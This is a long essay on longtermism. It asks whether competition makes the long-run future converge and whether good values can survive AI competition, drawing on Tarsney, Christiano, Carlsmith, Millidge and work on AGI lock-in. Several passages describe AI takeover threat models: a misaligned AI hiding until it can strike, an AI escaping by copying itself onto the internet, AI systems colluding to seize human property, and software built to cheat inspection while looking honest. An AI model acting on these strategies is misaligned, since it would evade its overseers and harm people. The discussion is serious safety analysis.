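Keyboards are weak evidence about moral change, and people who hope to steer the future often point to the abolition of slavery instead. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of its empire in 1833. France followed in 1848, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Slavery had been legal in much of the world for thousands of years, so this change was very fast. Historians disagree about whether slavery would have been abolished without the campaigns against it.

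MacAskill's definition, which Jakob (2022) explains in *Visualizations of the significance* on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the question more precise: of all the time the world will spend in a new state of affairs, what share would it have spent there anyway? If abolition would have come 50 years later without the campaigners, they spared millions of people from slavery but did not change the long-run outcome. If it would never have come, they may have changed that outcome too.

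Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the main causes of British abolition were the economic decline of Britain's Caribbean colonies and the rise of industry. On that view, the campaigners arrived at about the time slavery was becoming unprofitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave economy was still valuable and growing when Parliament ended the slave trade. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), traced the British antislavery movement to unusual circumstances around the American Revolution, and MacAskill leans towards this kind of explanation in *What We Owe the Future*.

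If Drescher is right, the slave trade was still profitable when Britain abolished it in 1807, which counts against the idea that economic competition decides everything. Even without abolition, industrial economies might have abandoned slavery later, for reasons that had not yet taken effect. But Germany and the Soviet Union both used forced labour on a huge scale in the 1940s, so industrial economies can clearly use it, at least for a while.

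The abolitions of slavery between 1833 and 1888 are weak evidence for convergence because the countries influenced one another. Lenski's flasks have no contact with each other, so if all 12 had evolved citrate use, that would have been 12 separate results. Countries, however, copy and coerce one another. Britain used its navy and its treaties to suppress other countries' slave trades, and campaigners borrowed arguments across borders. With this much influence between societies, the whole world could end up in one condition because of something that happened first in one place, so their agreement doesn't show what a different history would have produced.

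Nearly two centuries after the British law, no country openly defends slavery, though forced labour persists illegally. So a moral change can outlive the people who brought it about. But in the two-state model, a change with a 1% chance of reversal per century has about a 98% chance of surviving its first two centuries, and if the chance of reversal is 10%, the chance of survival is still 81%. We therefore can't tell from the record so far whether abolition is the kind of change that typically lasts 10,000 years or 1,000.

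### How fast do effects wash out?

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher then at Oxford, works out how much this matters in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022). He considers an action meant to put the world in a better state than it would otherwise be in. If it succeeds, the difference lasts until a later event either destroys the better state or would have brought it about anyway. After that, the world is as it would have been without the action.

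Tarsney assumes that cancelling events arrive at a constant rate r per year. The chance that none has happened by year t is then e^(−rt), and the value of the action is

expected value = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the amount by which the action raises the chance of the better state, and v(t) is how much better that state is in year t. The model with a 1% switching chance in each direction is the same thing in steps of a century, with r at about 0.0002 a year.

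Tarsney's worked example compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing human extinction has a tiny chance of a huge effect. To estimate p, he supposes that if all of humanity worked only on preventing extinction for the next thousand years, its chance of surviving them would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the ten quadrillion hours of work available, which makes p about 2 in 100 trillion. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic but uses it to test whether the case still holds. The table gives the value of preventing extinction as a multiple of the value of the health programme.

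| Average time between cancelling events | If humanity settles space | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

If humanity stays on Earth, the action becomes ten times as valuable when cancelling events are ten times rarer. With space settlement, it can become about 10,000 times as valuable, because the difference lasts ten times as long and settlers have time to reach a thousand times as much space. The two options break even at a rate of 0.000135 events a year with settlement, or one every 7,400 years, and at 0.000000012 a year without it, or one every 83 million years. The two-state model has one event every 5,000 years or so, which is too frequent for the action to break even in either case.

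These break-even rates are for preventing extinction. Extinction is hard to reverse, and a civilisation that survives may last a long time. Tarsney thinks the effects of reforming institutions or changing values may fade faster, because later generations can more easily undo such changes, or make them anyway if nobody does so now. This concern applies to steering, which consists largely of such changes.

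Nobody knows the true rate of cancelling events, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for acting. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be one event per 1,000 years or one per 100,000. The chance that the effect survives 10,000 years is then about 45%, almost entirely because the rate might be the lower one. Using the average of the two rates would give 0.6%. Tarsney finds that preventing extinction is about 47 times as valuable as the health programme even if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events are then at least a million years apart on average. He is uneasy about this result because it makes the decision depend on very small probabilities of enormous gains.

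Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry raised a different problem in a 2022 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now, so p, which is a guess, has to account for everything that could go wrong before then. Someone who doubts that people can foresee the results of their actions even ten years ahead will not accept that they can do so a thousand years ahead. The critics also point out that an action can backfire, and no value of r corrects for that.

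Tarsney assumes that cancelling events occur at a constant rate, independent of what anyone did earlier, which is more plausible for asteroids than for rivals. If a better state puts its members at a disadvantage, rivals keep pushing against it and the rate stays high for as long as competition lasts. If the state strengthens its members, as cooperation does above the one-third threshold, small disturbances die away and the rate could be extremely low. How fast the effects of present choices fade may therefore depend on the particular change.

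### Competition among AI systems

This evidence from bacteria, products and human societies is enough to reject the claim that competition always leads to the same place. It can't establish how a world of advanced AI would behave, because AI would change several of the conditions that determine whether outcomes converge or depend on the starting point. Some of those changes would favor convergence and others path-dependence.

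Faster change would make effects fade sooner in calendar time. If a society run largely by AI went through a century's worth of change every decade, the 1% chance of switching would apply per decade, and only 13% of an initial difference would remain after a thousand years. Rare innovations could also arrive sooner, because AI systems could search for improvements deliberately and copy them from rivals, while the bacteria had to wait for chance mutations. If the one population that evolved the ability to use citrate could have passed it to the others, all 12 would probably have had it long ago.

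Copying would make societies alike more reliably than it would make the outcome independent of history. If most of the world's AI systems descended from one or two early designs, an accidental feature of those designs could appear everywhere. Countries would then appear to have converged, but a different history might have made them all alike in a different way. This is the most plausible way for Grace's claim about the first human-level AI to be right even under strong competition. It still requires later systems to keep the features they inherited when better ones become available.

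Arthur's distinction also applies to AI. AI that helps build better AI is a clear case of success leading to further success, and it could turn a small lead into a lasting one. Shortages of chips, electricity and new ideas have the opposite effect, because they make each further step more expensive for the leader and give others time to catch up. Which effect is stronger could change as the technology matures. Experience with typewriters and cars may be a limited guide, because it covers only decades and products that could not redesign themselves.

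## Can good values survive competition?

Competition removes traits that put their owners at a disadvantage, but an actor's values might not put it at a disadvantage. Two firms that both want money will make many of the same decisions, even if one owner plans to spend the profits on hospitals and the other on yachts. If AI systems with different aims also competed in the same way as each other, selection would not favour any of those aims, and the initial mix of values could last. Step 2 of the argument from competition, that the same winners emerge whatever the starting conditions, would then be false for values, even if the competition never ended.

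### Influence first, values later

In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a world in which misaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the rest. Building on an argument by another researcher, Jessica Taylor, he argues that humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. With equal resources and the same strategy, each of the hundred players could expect 1% of the future, so humans could expect to keep 99% of it. They could do better still by working together to shut the AI down.

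The argument assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, humans with similar resources have a matching strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they value. This is the "strategy-stealing assumption" of the post's title, named after an argument in game theory. In some two-player games, an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy.

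Copying a rival's strategy protects a majority much better than a minority. Actors with 1% of the world's resources can't copy a strategy that requires 99%, such as using overwhelming force. Even a majority may do better with a different strategy. One reader objected that a small rogue AI would probably hide until it could strike. Humans would gain little by hiding too and would do better to destroy the AI, but they would first have to know it existed.

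Christiano had earlier made a similar point about saving. If everyone invests everything they have, each set of values keeps its share of the world. If some people consume part of their resources, people with very patient values eventually hold the great majority of resources. On this view, competition selects for caring about the far future, which is compatible with caring about other people. Someone who cares about the far future less than the average actor starts with a smaller effective share. Christiano thinks this may give misaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing what happens afterwards.

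He also lists ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that humans may be unable to make advanced AI pursue their goals. A misaligned AI could then out-think any AI that humans could safely use, and humans couldn't copy its strategies. Reckless actors may also do better in negotiations, because they can make threats that more careful actors give in to. In the comments, he adds that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

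Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. He also saw a conflict between making AI obedient and making it competitive. An AI that defers to its users will also act on their mistakes, and users may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano answered that users needn't give narrow orders such as "start a car company". They could ask the AI to gain influence on their behalf and keep them in control of it.

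Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier proposals had seemed to involve much narrower requests, and suspected that he had narrow requests in mind when he argued for safety and broad ones when he argued for competitiveness. Christiano said that the narrow methods were steps in training, and that the finished AI would serve what its users would want on reflection. Another reader then counted six possible meanings of "short-term preferences." The exchange doesn't settle how people could supervise a strategy they can't follow. If they always need extra time to check what their AI is doing, safety may put them at a disadvantage for as long as the competition lasts.

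Dai also noticed that people were using the same name for the assumption and the goal of making it true, and Christiano agreed that the goal needed its own name. The goal matters more for influencing the long-run future. If research done before advanced AI made safety only a small competitive disadvantage, good values could survive a long competition that would otherwise have eliminated them.

### Which costs compound

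Suppose actors with good values start with 99% of the world's resources. Their rivals start with 1%, and the rivals' resources grow at 3% a year. The table shows the share that the good actors keep if their values put them at a disadvantage.

| Cost of having good values | Share after 1,000 years | Share after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% |
| Half of their resources, once, at the start | 98% | 98% |
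| 1 point of annual growth for the first 100 years | 97% | 97% |
| 0.1 points of annual growth forever | 97% | 0.4% |
| 1 point of annual growth forever | 0.4% | practically 0% |

A one-off loss changes the ratio between the two sides once. Losing half of everything cuts it from 99 to 49.5, where it stays, because both sides then grow at the same rate. If the cost is permanent and takes c off the growth rate, the ratio after t years is

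99 × e^(−ct)

If c is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, the two sides are equal after about 4,600 years. For the first thousand years, this permanent disadvantage does no more damage than the larger one that ends after a century. By the end of that period the share is the same in both cases, but under the permanent disadvantage it is still falling.

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* describes a case where a head start matters. A company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars on an AI called Alice, which escapes by copying itself onto the internet. Alpha begins with between 100 and a million times as many resources as Alice, so Alice would not quickly outgrow it and take over the world, even though Alice avoids the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI safe and keeping it that way. If the tax lowers Alpha's annual growth by one percentage point, Alice needs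 about 460 years to catch up from the smaller gap and 1,380 from the larger one. Alpha could use that time to reduce the tax or find Alice.

Two things could shorten the wait. The essay's main claim is that an escaped AI carries intellectual property worth a non-trivial fraction of the world's wealth, so Alice may not start so far behind. And if AI made growth so fast that the tax reduced it by 100 percentage points a year, Alice would need only about five to 14 years.

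Fast growth also makes one-off setbacks more damaging. If the good actors stop growing for five years to make their AI safe, and their rivals keep growing at 3% a year, the ratio of the good actors' resources to their rivals' falls from 99 to about 85. If the rivals' resources instead grow about 2.7-fold each year, the ratio falls to about 0.67, which leaves the good actors with 40% of the world. They keep that 40% if they then grow as fast as their rivals, so Dai and Christiano can both be right.

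A harder problem with putting values off until later is that the competition may never end. In that case, an actor that always spends a fixed fraction of its resources on what it values is at a permanent disadvantage, but it could spend a shrinking fraction instead. Suppose the good actors start by spending 0.1% of their resources a year, and that rate falls by 0.1% of its value each year. In the long run, they would be left with about 97% of the world. While the economy grows at 3% a year, the amount they spend each year also rises. If growth stops, that amount shrinks towards zero, and the world could contain very little of what the good actors value even though they own almost all of it.

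### Four ways for goodness to lose

In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated several worries that people often treat as one. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He fears that whenever actors can give up some of these for power, those who do are more likely to win. He also assumes, though he admits it isn't obvious, that a good long-run future needs agents with real power who are trying to bring it about.

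Carlsmith thinks human workers will lose, because AI will do almost every job more efficiently once technology has advanced as far as it can. He doubts that a taste for human priests and poets will change this much. But the values that direct labour don't have to be the worker's own. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it and the children benefit. Similarly, AI could earn money and fight wars on people's behalf, then give them the proceeds to use as they like. Carlsmith finds this picture strange, but it shows how human values could remain competitive after human labour no longer is.

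Good values also lose if it is harder to point AI at goodness than at something easy to measure, such as clicks. This extra difficulty is called the alignment tax, and whether it compounds depends on its form. The tax is a one-time effort if researchers discover a method of training safe AI that takes no extra resources to use, but it is permanent if every safe system needs more supervision than an unsafe one. Carlsmith argues that good values could still be at a disadvantage even if researchers removed this tax altogether.

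Some conflicts leave everyone worse off, whatever their values. Rivals might race to settle the universe and waste much of its resources on going faster, or build huge arsenals because the other side is doing the same. All would prefer to go slower or arm less. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about these conflicts, because every party wants to avoid the waste and better technology may help them make promises that others can trust.

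He worries most that the content of good values could itself be a handicap, and he gives several examples. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which they would hate and their rivals wouldn't mind. They may have to protect fragile human bodies. It may be easier to persuade people of some bad values. Agents who don't stop to ask whether a plan is wrong may move faster, even if they would regret the plan after thinking about it.

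These examples don't all support the same conclusion. A questioner remarked that bad agents may also have things they refuse to do, and Carlsmith agreed that he was choosing the rivals that make the problem look worst. Very likely, some possible set of values has an advantage over good ones. But this matters only if rivals with such an advantage actually appear, so a ban on creating a few kinds of agent might be enough for good values to survive.

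### Rivals that only want to grow

Carlsmith's hardest case is what he calls a locust, an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He compares it with a paperclip maximiser, the standard imaginary example of an AI with a pointless goal. A locust would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, but a paperclip maximiser would not, because it wants to make something out of the galaxy's resources. If burning galaxies does help in the competition for resources, anyone who wants to keep them for some other purpose falls behind.

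The paperclip maximiser would agree to a treaty against burning galaxies because it also loses from the waste, but locusts have nothing to gain from one. Similarly, agents that like building weapons for their own sake have nothing to gain from a treaty against an arms race.

Selection could push ordinary agents in this direction by small steps, because someone who first wanted power for other reasons and comes to value it for itself may gain a slight advantage. In an older online debate about such values, one participant argued that anyone who gave up nearly everything they valued to compete would be just one more replicator fighting for resources. Another agreed, but said the real choice was whether to give up a few of the things people value now or risk losing many more later.

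How much locusts could take depends partly on defence dominance. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought defence dominance was about 80% likely in space, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Another reader warned that a race to launch space probes would favour whoever spent the least time reflecting. That reader also raised the danger of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. A small group, or even one careless actor with few resources, might be able to trigger it without winning any competition.

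Carlsmith leaves open that a locust world could have some value. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and become as intelligent as possible. If any mind capable of modelling itself is conscious, they would be conscious. He is less hopeful about love, because cooperation can be useful without anyone being kind to the weak. Competitive strength also depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Many ways of life might therefore coexist and keep changing. He suggests people might feel about such a world as they feel about nature today. But he thinks unconstrained competition is likely enough to be terrible that people shouldn't simply accept it.

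The remedy frightens him as well. To prevent locusts, someone would have to forbid the creation of certain minds, and perhaps limit reproduction, space settlement, military power or technical progress. He compares this to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The people who set up such controls might hope for wise and limited rules but get a totalitarian state, or a stagnant one that protects itself from challengers as the old guilds did. They would also have to watch for selection inside their own institutions. A civilisation that had restrained itself could also lose to aliens that hadn't, although he guesses that none are close enough to matter.

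Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least to keep out locust-like values. When a questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he agreed that he wasn't departing far from that. His conclusion supports endless competition less than the strategy-stealing argument does. Good values may survive competition with most rivals, but he expects them to need rules about who can compete.

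### Successors with different values

*Will Values and Competition Decouple?* (2022) centres on the argument that an agent that doesn't mind what its successors value may have an advantage over one that does. Decoupling would mean that competition no longer affects which values dominate. It could happen if one AI took over with fixed goals, or if many AI systems could all design successors that shared their values perfectly, which would freeze the original mix. The author gives a probability of more than 30% that neither happens and competition keeps shaping values indefinitely, and by the end of the essay considers this at least comparably likely to the alternatives.

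Agents who love hard work should outcompete agents who love pleasure, unless the pleasure-lovers are sensible enough to work just as hard now and enjoy themselves later, which is called strategy-stealing. The author argues that this works only if they, or the successors they build, still love pleasure when the time comes, and making sure of that takes effort. Agents who are happy for any successor to have power can skip the checks, experiment with new designs and copy themselves freely. The author compares them to countries whose colonies broke away and became very influential.

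A defender of decoupling could answer that an AI could store its goals in a separate component and copy that component unchanged into each successor. The author thinks real AI systems are too messy for this, and that the component might not keep producing the same behaviour once the rest of the system changed. A defender could also answer that human values drift because people die and can't read one another's minds, and that neither will be true of AI. The author replies that authoritarian governments have tried hardest to control what their people believe, but the strictest of them don't govern today's most powerful societies. This is weak evidence, because censorship also suppresses useful information, and AI systems might preserve values without censorship.

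Carelessness about successors doesn't help the careless agent's own values. Suppose a careful group grows at 2.9% a year because it spends a little on checking its successors, while a careless group grows at 3% but 1% of it adopts new values each year. The part of the careless group that keeps its original values grows at only about 2%, so it falls behind the careful group. But if those who adopt new values are careless too, the careless group as a whole still grows at 3% and eventually overtakes the careful one, while its values keep changing.

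Selection also works against extreme carelessness, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it passes on none of its traits. The author therefore expects an intermediate level of stability to win. In an appendix labelled as pure speculation, the author suggests that this level is lower near a frontier, where agents can grab unclaimed resources or try new kinds of mind, and higher where little is left to claim.

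If this is right, people can't give an AI human values, let it compete through enormous changes and expect those values to survive intact. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have the same difficulty preserving its goal. The author guesses that a future run by the resulting mixture of AI systems would be about 10% as good as one in which humans stay in control, and roughly as good as one run by an unknown alien species.

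The essay leaves room for early choices to matter. Each agent's best strategy depends on what the others do, so there may be many stable outcomes, and living things still carry genes and behaviour inherited from ancestors that faced fierce competition hundreds of millions of years ago. The author recommends building AI systems whose own flourishing would be valuable, so that the future could be good even if they stopped serving human aims. Brain emulations are the clearest example, because they would begin with human values. This is a reason, not given in Grace's post, to prefer a world that starts with emulations, although the author doubts that they will arrive before human-level AI.

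### Competition as a source of good values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic about competition itself. In a December 2025 talk, published in January 2026, he pointed out that human values came from ruthless competition. If such competition always destroyed everything worth having, it could not have produced people who care about one another.

He starts with plankton, which compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for others, so specialists do well. Each species also creates opportunities for new ones, and the more common a species becomes, the more others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it. These pressures maintain variety, although a varied world could still be bad.

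Cooperation evolved because groups beat individuals, and Millidge thinks many human feelings help to maintain it. Affection holds allies together, and anger makes people punish cheats even when it would be easier to let them go. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as honour, justice and liberalism, which let larger groups work together. Competing AI systems might develop something similar for the same reasons. Language models have already learned these ideas well, because people have written so much about them. Carlsmith is more cautious about the record of liberal societies, since about a hundred years of success is weak evidence about all possible political systems.

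Repeated dealings are one of the conditions that Millidge's argument needs, and a simple game shows why. Two agents each earn 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. An agent that cheats a cooperator earns 5, but the victim never cooperates with it again. If there is always a chance w of another round, cooperating pays at least as well as cheating when

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w)

This is true when w is at least one half. If the agents expect to meet only once, or can't remember who cheated them, they do better by cheating.

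Millidge also requires agents to have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and to have enough to gain from trade. They must be able to communicate well and to detect and punish cheating. They also can't be too good at calculation. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could do so might cooperate only as long as cooperation benefited it, without having anything that a moral philosopher would call values.

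AI could meet some of these conditions better than humans do. AI systems might share thoughts directly, inspect each other for signs of deception and remember a betrayal indefinitely. They might also merge, as single cells once joined to form animals. Millidge expects that a large merged mind would need values broad enough to attract other minds, unless it was already powerful enough to do without them. But one AI could become stronger than all the rest combined, and AI systems obsessed with a single goal would have less to trade than people who want many things. Perfect monitoring could also remove the need for trust, along with some of the feelings that evolved to support it.

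### Whether the cooperation would include humans

Several readers accepted that AI systems might cooperate but doubted that humans would benefit. One compared such a world to an economy made up only of corporations. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful to people, but nobody would value a world of corporations for its own sake. Another pointed out that humans cooperate well with each other but have treated other species badly.

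The same warning applies to the repeated game, which assumes that the victim can respond by refusing to cooperate. If a much stronger agent can take 5 in every round, the prospect of more rounds gives it no reason to accept 3. Humans would be in the weaker agent's position if they could neither help AI systems much nor stop them.

AI systems might respect human property because they would want secure property rights for themselves. If they seized everything humans owned, each might fear being next, just as people would worry if the state took all the wealth of everyone over 80. But the AI systems could agree to take property only from humans and to enforce property rights among themselves. Whether they could trust one another to stop there would depend on how clear the line between AI and humans was, and on how many AI systems stood to lose by crossing it.

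Another reader thought Millidge confused friendship with useful alliance. A person who values a friend for the friend's own sake will often stay loyal when loyalty no longer benefits them, but someone who has merely learned that friendly behaviour works will drop it when circumstances change, as children stop asking their parents for lifts once they can drive. Evolution gave humans some lasting attachments, but AI systems clever enough to work out when cooperation is useful might never need them.

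Millidge largely accepted this. He answered that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so systematically, and that the cooperation it leads to doesn't have to involve humans. In the talk, he suggested making as many AI systems as possible share at least some human values, so that they would band together against any that didn't, and connecting human brains more directly to AI. The first suggestion seems more promising, because people wouldn't have to compete as workers or thinkers if enough of the competitors cared about them. It would still fail if caring about people slowed those AI systems down even slightly and the others were free to keep growing.

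## Could anything stop the competition or make its early results permanent?

A small handicap is fatal only if competition lasts long enough for it to compound. Assadi considers three conditions that could end the competition first: a world government, strong coordination between states, and a strong advantage for defenders. Anyone who thinks that an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of them can work out a minimum for its probability:

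P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

The second probability is conditional on there being no world government, and the third on there being no strong coordination either. Someone who puts each of the three at 50% has to give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. If the three are equal, each has to be below about 22% to bring the minimum under 1%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and do nothing about competition. But people who think agents with good values can copy any winning strategy don't have to accept the minimum, because on their view competition could continue forever without producing a world that nobody wanted.

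### A world government

A government with a monopoly on force everywhere could ban practices that give those who adopt them an advantage but make the long-run future worse. It could also require practices that would otherwise put people at a disadvantage. For instance, if it limited the copying of digital minds, the minds most eager to copy themselves could not take over.

Assadi points to a long trend towards larger units as evidence that such a government might appear. Animals came after single cells, followed by colonies and packs. Human bands gave way to cities, empires and a world economy with a few superpowers. He also gives the obvious reply that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Competitors could keep getting bigger without there ever being only one.

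States might voluntarily hand over power to an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it finds building nuclear weapons, but it can't use force to stop that country. An international body that could enforce its own decisions would be a world government. Assadi warns against looking for the origins of a world government only in existing institutions. In 600 AD, someone wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Byzantine and Persian empires and failed to foresee the rise of Islam.

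The other route is conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States today, to perhaps 95%. That would be a much bigger leap than Britain's, whose economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%, while reaching 95% would require more than 100-fold growth.

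Even 95% might not be enough, because nuclear weapons let poor countries resist rich ones. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more influence than its economy alone would. But if only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without getting any richer.

Several countries might also accelerate at about the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was. A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition would resume with hundreds of millions of years left before the Earth became uninhabitable. Hanson, whom Assadi cites, worries that a government without rivals would slowly decay because nothing would force it to keep working well.

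### Agreements between rivals

Rivals can sometimes limit competition without a ruler. The political economist Elinor Ostrom described how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. On a larger scale, governments agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

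Both agreements were easier than one on advanced AI is likely to be. Fishers could easily see when someone was in the wrong spot, and a country that gave up CFCs didn't have to fear conquest by one that kept them.

Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even rational rivals may fail to agree. One reason is that they have different information. A country can't easily prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without making them easier to find. Another is that they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so it gets 60% of the disputed territory. The territory makes that country stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more later.

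Technology might help with both problems. Cryptography can sometimes let one side prove a fact without revealing anything else. Rival countries could put down large deposits that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

Assadi also gives a good reason to doubt the robots. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to imagine two countries checking each other's nuclear disarmament, and to write inspection software that looked honest but cheated. The winning program changed how much data it analysed so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead, which could have let a country get credit for dismantling fakes.

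Some futurists expect AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly because they will be able to read one another's code. Assadi replies that if those systems resemble today's, they may learn little more from one another's code than we could learn from looking at one another's brains. He is more sympathetic to the idea that wealth makes agreement easier. The richer people are, the less they gain from taking what their neighbours have, and the more they stand to lose in a fight. But this is a fact about human psychology, and AI systems might never feel that they had enough.

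### A strong advantage for defenders

If attacking is hard enough, a society can ignore its rivals and live as it likes. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers took over most of the good land on the continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the islands, so the islanders didn't have to compete with them.

That protection ended when ships improved. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill makes the same point about castles and trenches, which favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. A defensive advantage lasts only if it survives every later invention. This would be easier at what MacAskill calls technological maturity, when civilisation has discovered almost everything there is to discover, so no new weapon will take away any advantage defenders have by then.

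The advantage also helps only groups that still have resources when it begins. Until then, groups whose values take a lot of resources to pursue would have to compete hard and save what they would rather use, and Assadi isn't sure people would be willing to wait that long.

The first and third conditions are linked. Weapons that favour attackers leave small societies unprotected, but they also make it easier for one power to conquer the rest and form a world government. This is one reason the minimum has to use conditional probabilities.

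### How AI could enforce a constitution

Even without rivals, institutions change because rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and written rules lose some of their original meaning. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for roughly what advanced AI means here, could remove these causes of change. They think AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and that institutions built on AGI could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this would be feasible, but do not predict that anyone will do it.

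Daily life could still change after this kind of lock-in. A constitution could be permanent while fashions, technologies and even governments changed under it.

MacAskill summarises their method by imagining a hegemon, a single power or alliance that dominates the world. If the hegemon wanted to make its constitution permanent, it could do the following.

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
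2. Give this AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police AI could obey the constitution, look out for attempts to build disloyal AI, and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. Restart the original version from time to time, and have it check whether AI systems that have kept learning still have the goals they started with.

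MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

Copying works extremely well against accidents that happen independently. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the AGI replaces lost copies at the end of the year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. But the copies share any mistake in the original, such as a misunderstanding of the constitution, and nobody yet knows how to be sure that an AGI has the goals its makers intended.

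Restarting the original is a partial answer to the argument that AI systems are too messy to pass on their goals intact. The hegemon wouldn't need every successor to inherit its goals perfectly, as long as the original could notice when one had strayed. That could still be difficult if the successor were much more capable than the original and lived in a world the original had never seen. The original would need a long briefing before it could judge the successor, and whoever gave the briefing would have a good chance of influencing the judgment.

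The method doesn't require a hegemon. A country could use it within its own borders, and this would have a lasting effect on the long run if the country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also use it to make a treaty binding, by building all their military and police AI to obey it and giving each other ways to verify this. They would need to understand the AI well enough to rule out hidden disloyalty, the problem the programming contest exposed.

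But without a hegemon, the checks could put a country at a lasting disadvantage to rivals that let their AI systems change freely. So the method preserves values in a competitive world only if the checks cause practically no disadvantage or something stops faster-growing rivals from taking over.

### People and minds that last

MacAskill describes three more technologies that would let values survive in people and digital minds, with or without institutions to enforce them.

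One way early results could become permanent is if rulers lived much longer. Even the most powerful rulers have always died. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if outsiders had left it alone. That may be too confident, since each copy would presumably have shared Stalin's ambition and distrust of colleagues.

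The design of new minds could also make early results permanent. Most future minds will probably be AI, and their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator who could design citizens to sincerely support him wouldn't need secret police. A free society could also lock in its values this way without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If morality advances in the same way, people who give every new mind the moral views of their own time could end that progress.

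Finally, people may learn to change their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might come under social pressure to make whatever opinions were respectable at the time permanent in themselves. Some changes would also leave people with no reason to reverse them, such as choosing to obey a teacher and to want to keep obeying.

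All three technologies could work in a world with many powers, but they don't protect the people whose values they preserve. An immortal ruler with unshakeable beliefs can still lose a war, and may be more likely to if those beliefs are false. The technologies therefore affect the long run only if the people or minds that use them also keep their power.

| Mechanism | Does it need a single winner? | What else does it need? |
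|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Yes | No break-up from within |
| AI-enforced institutions | No | World dominance, a treaty that holds or a secure share of power |
| Settlement of space | No | Star systems that are easy to defend |
| Long life, designed minds and self-modification | No | Owners who keep their power |

### Would an early lead last?

MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, because rapid progress in AI could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. The usual objection is that rivals catch up, because new technologies spread and followers can copy what leaders had to discover.

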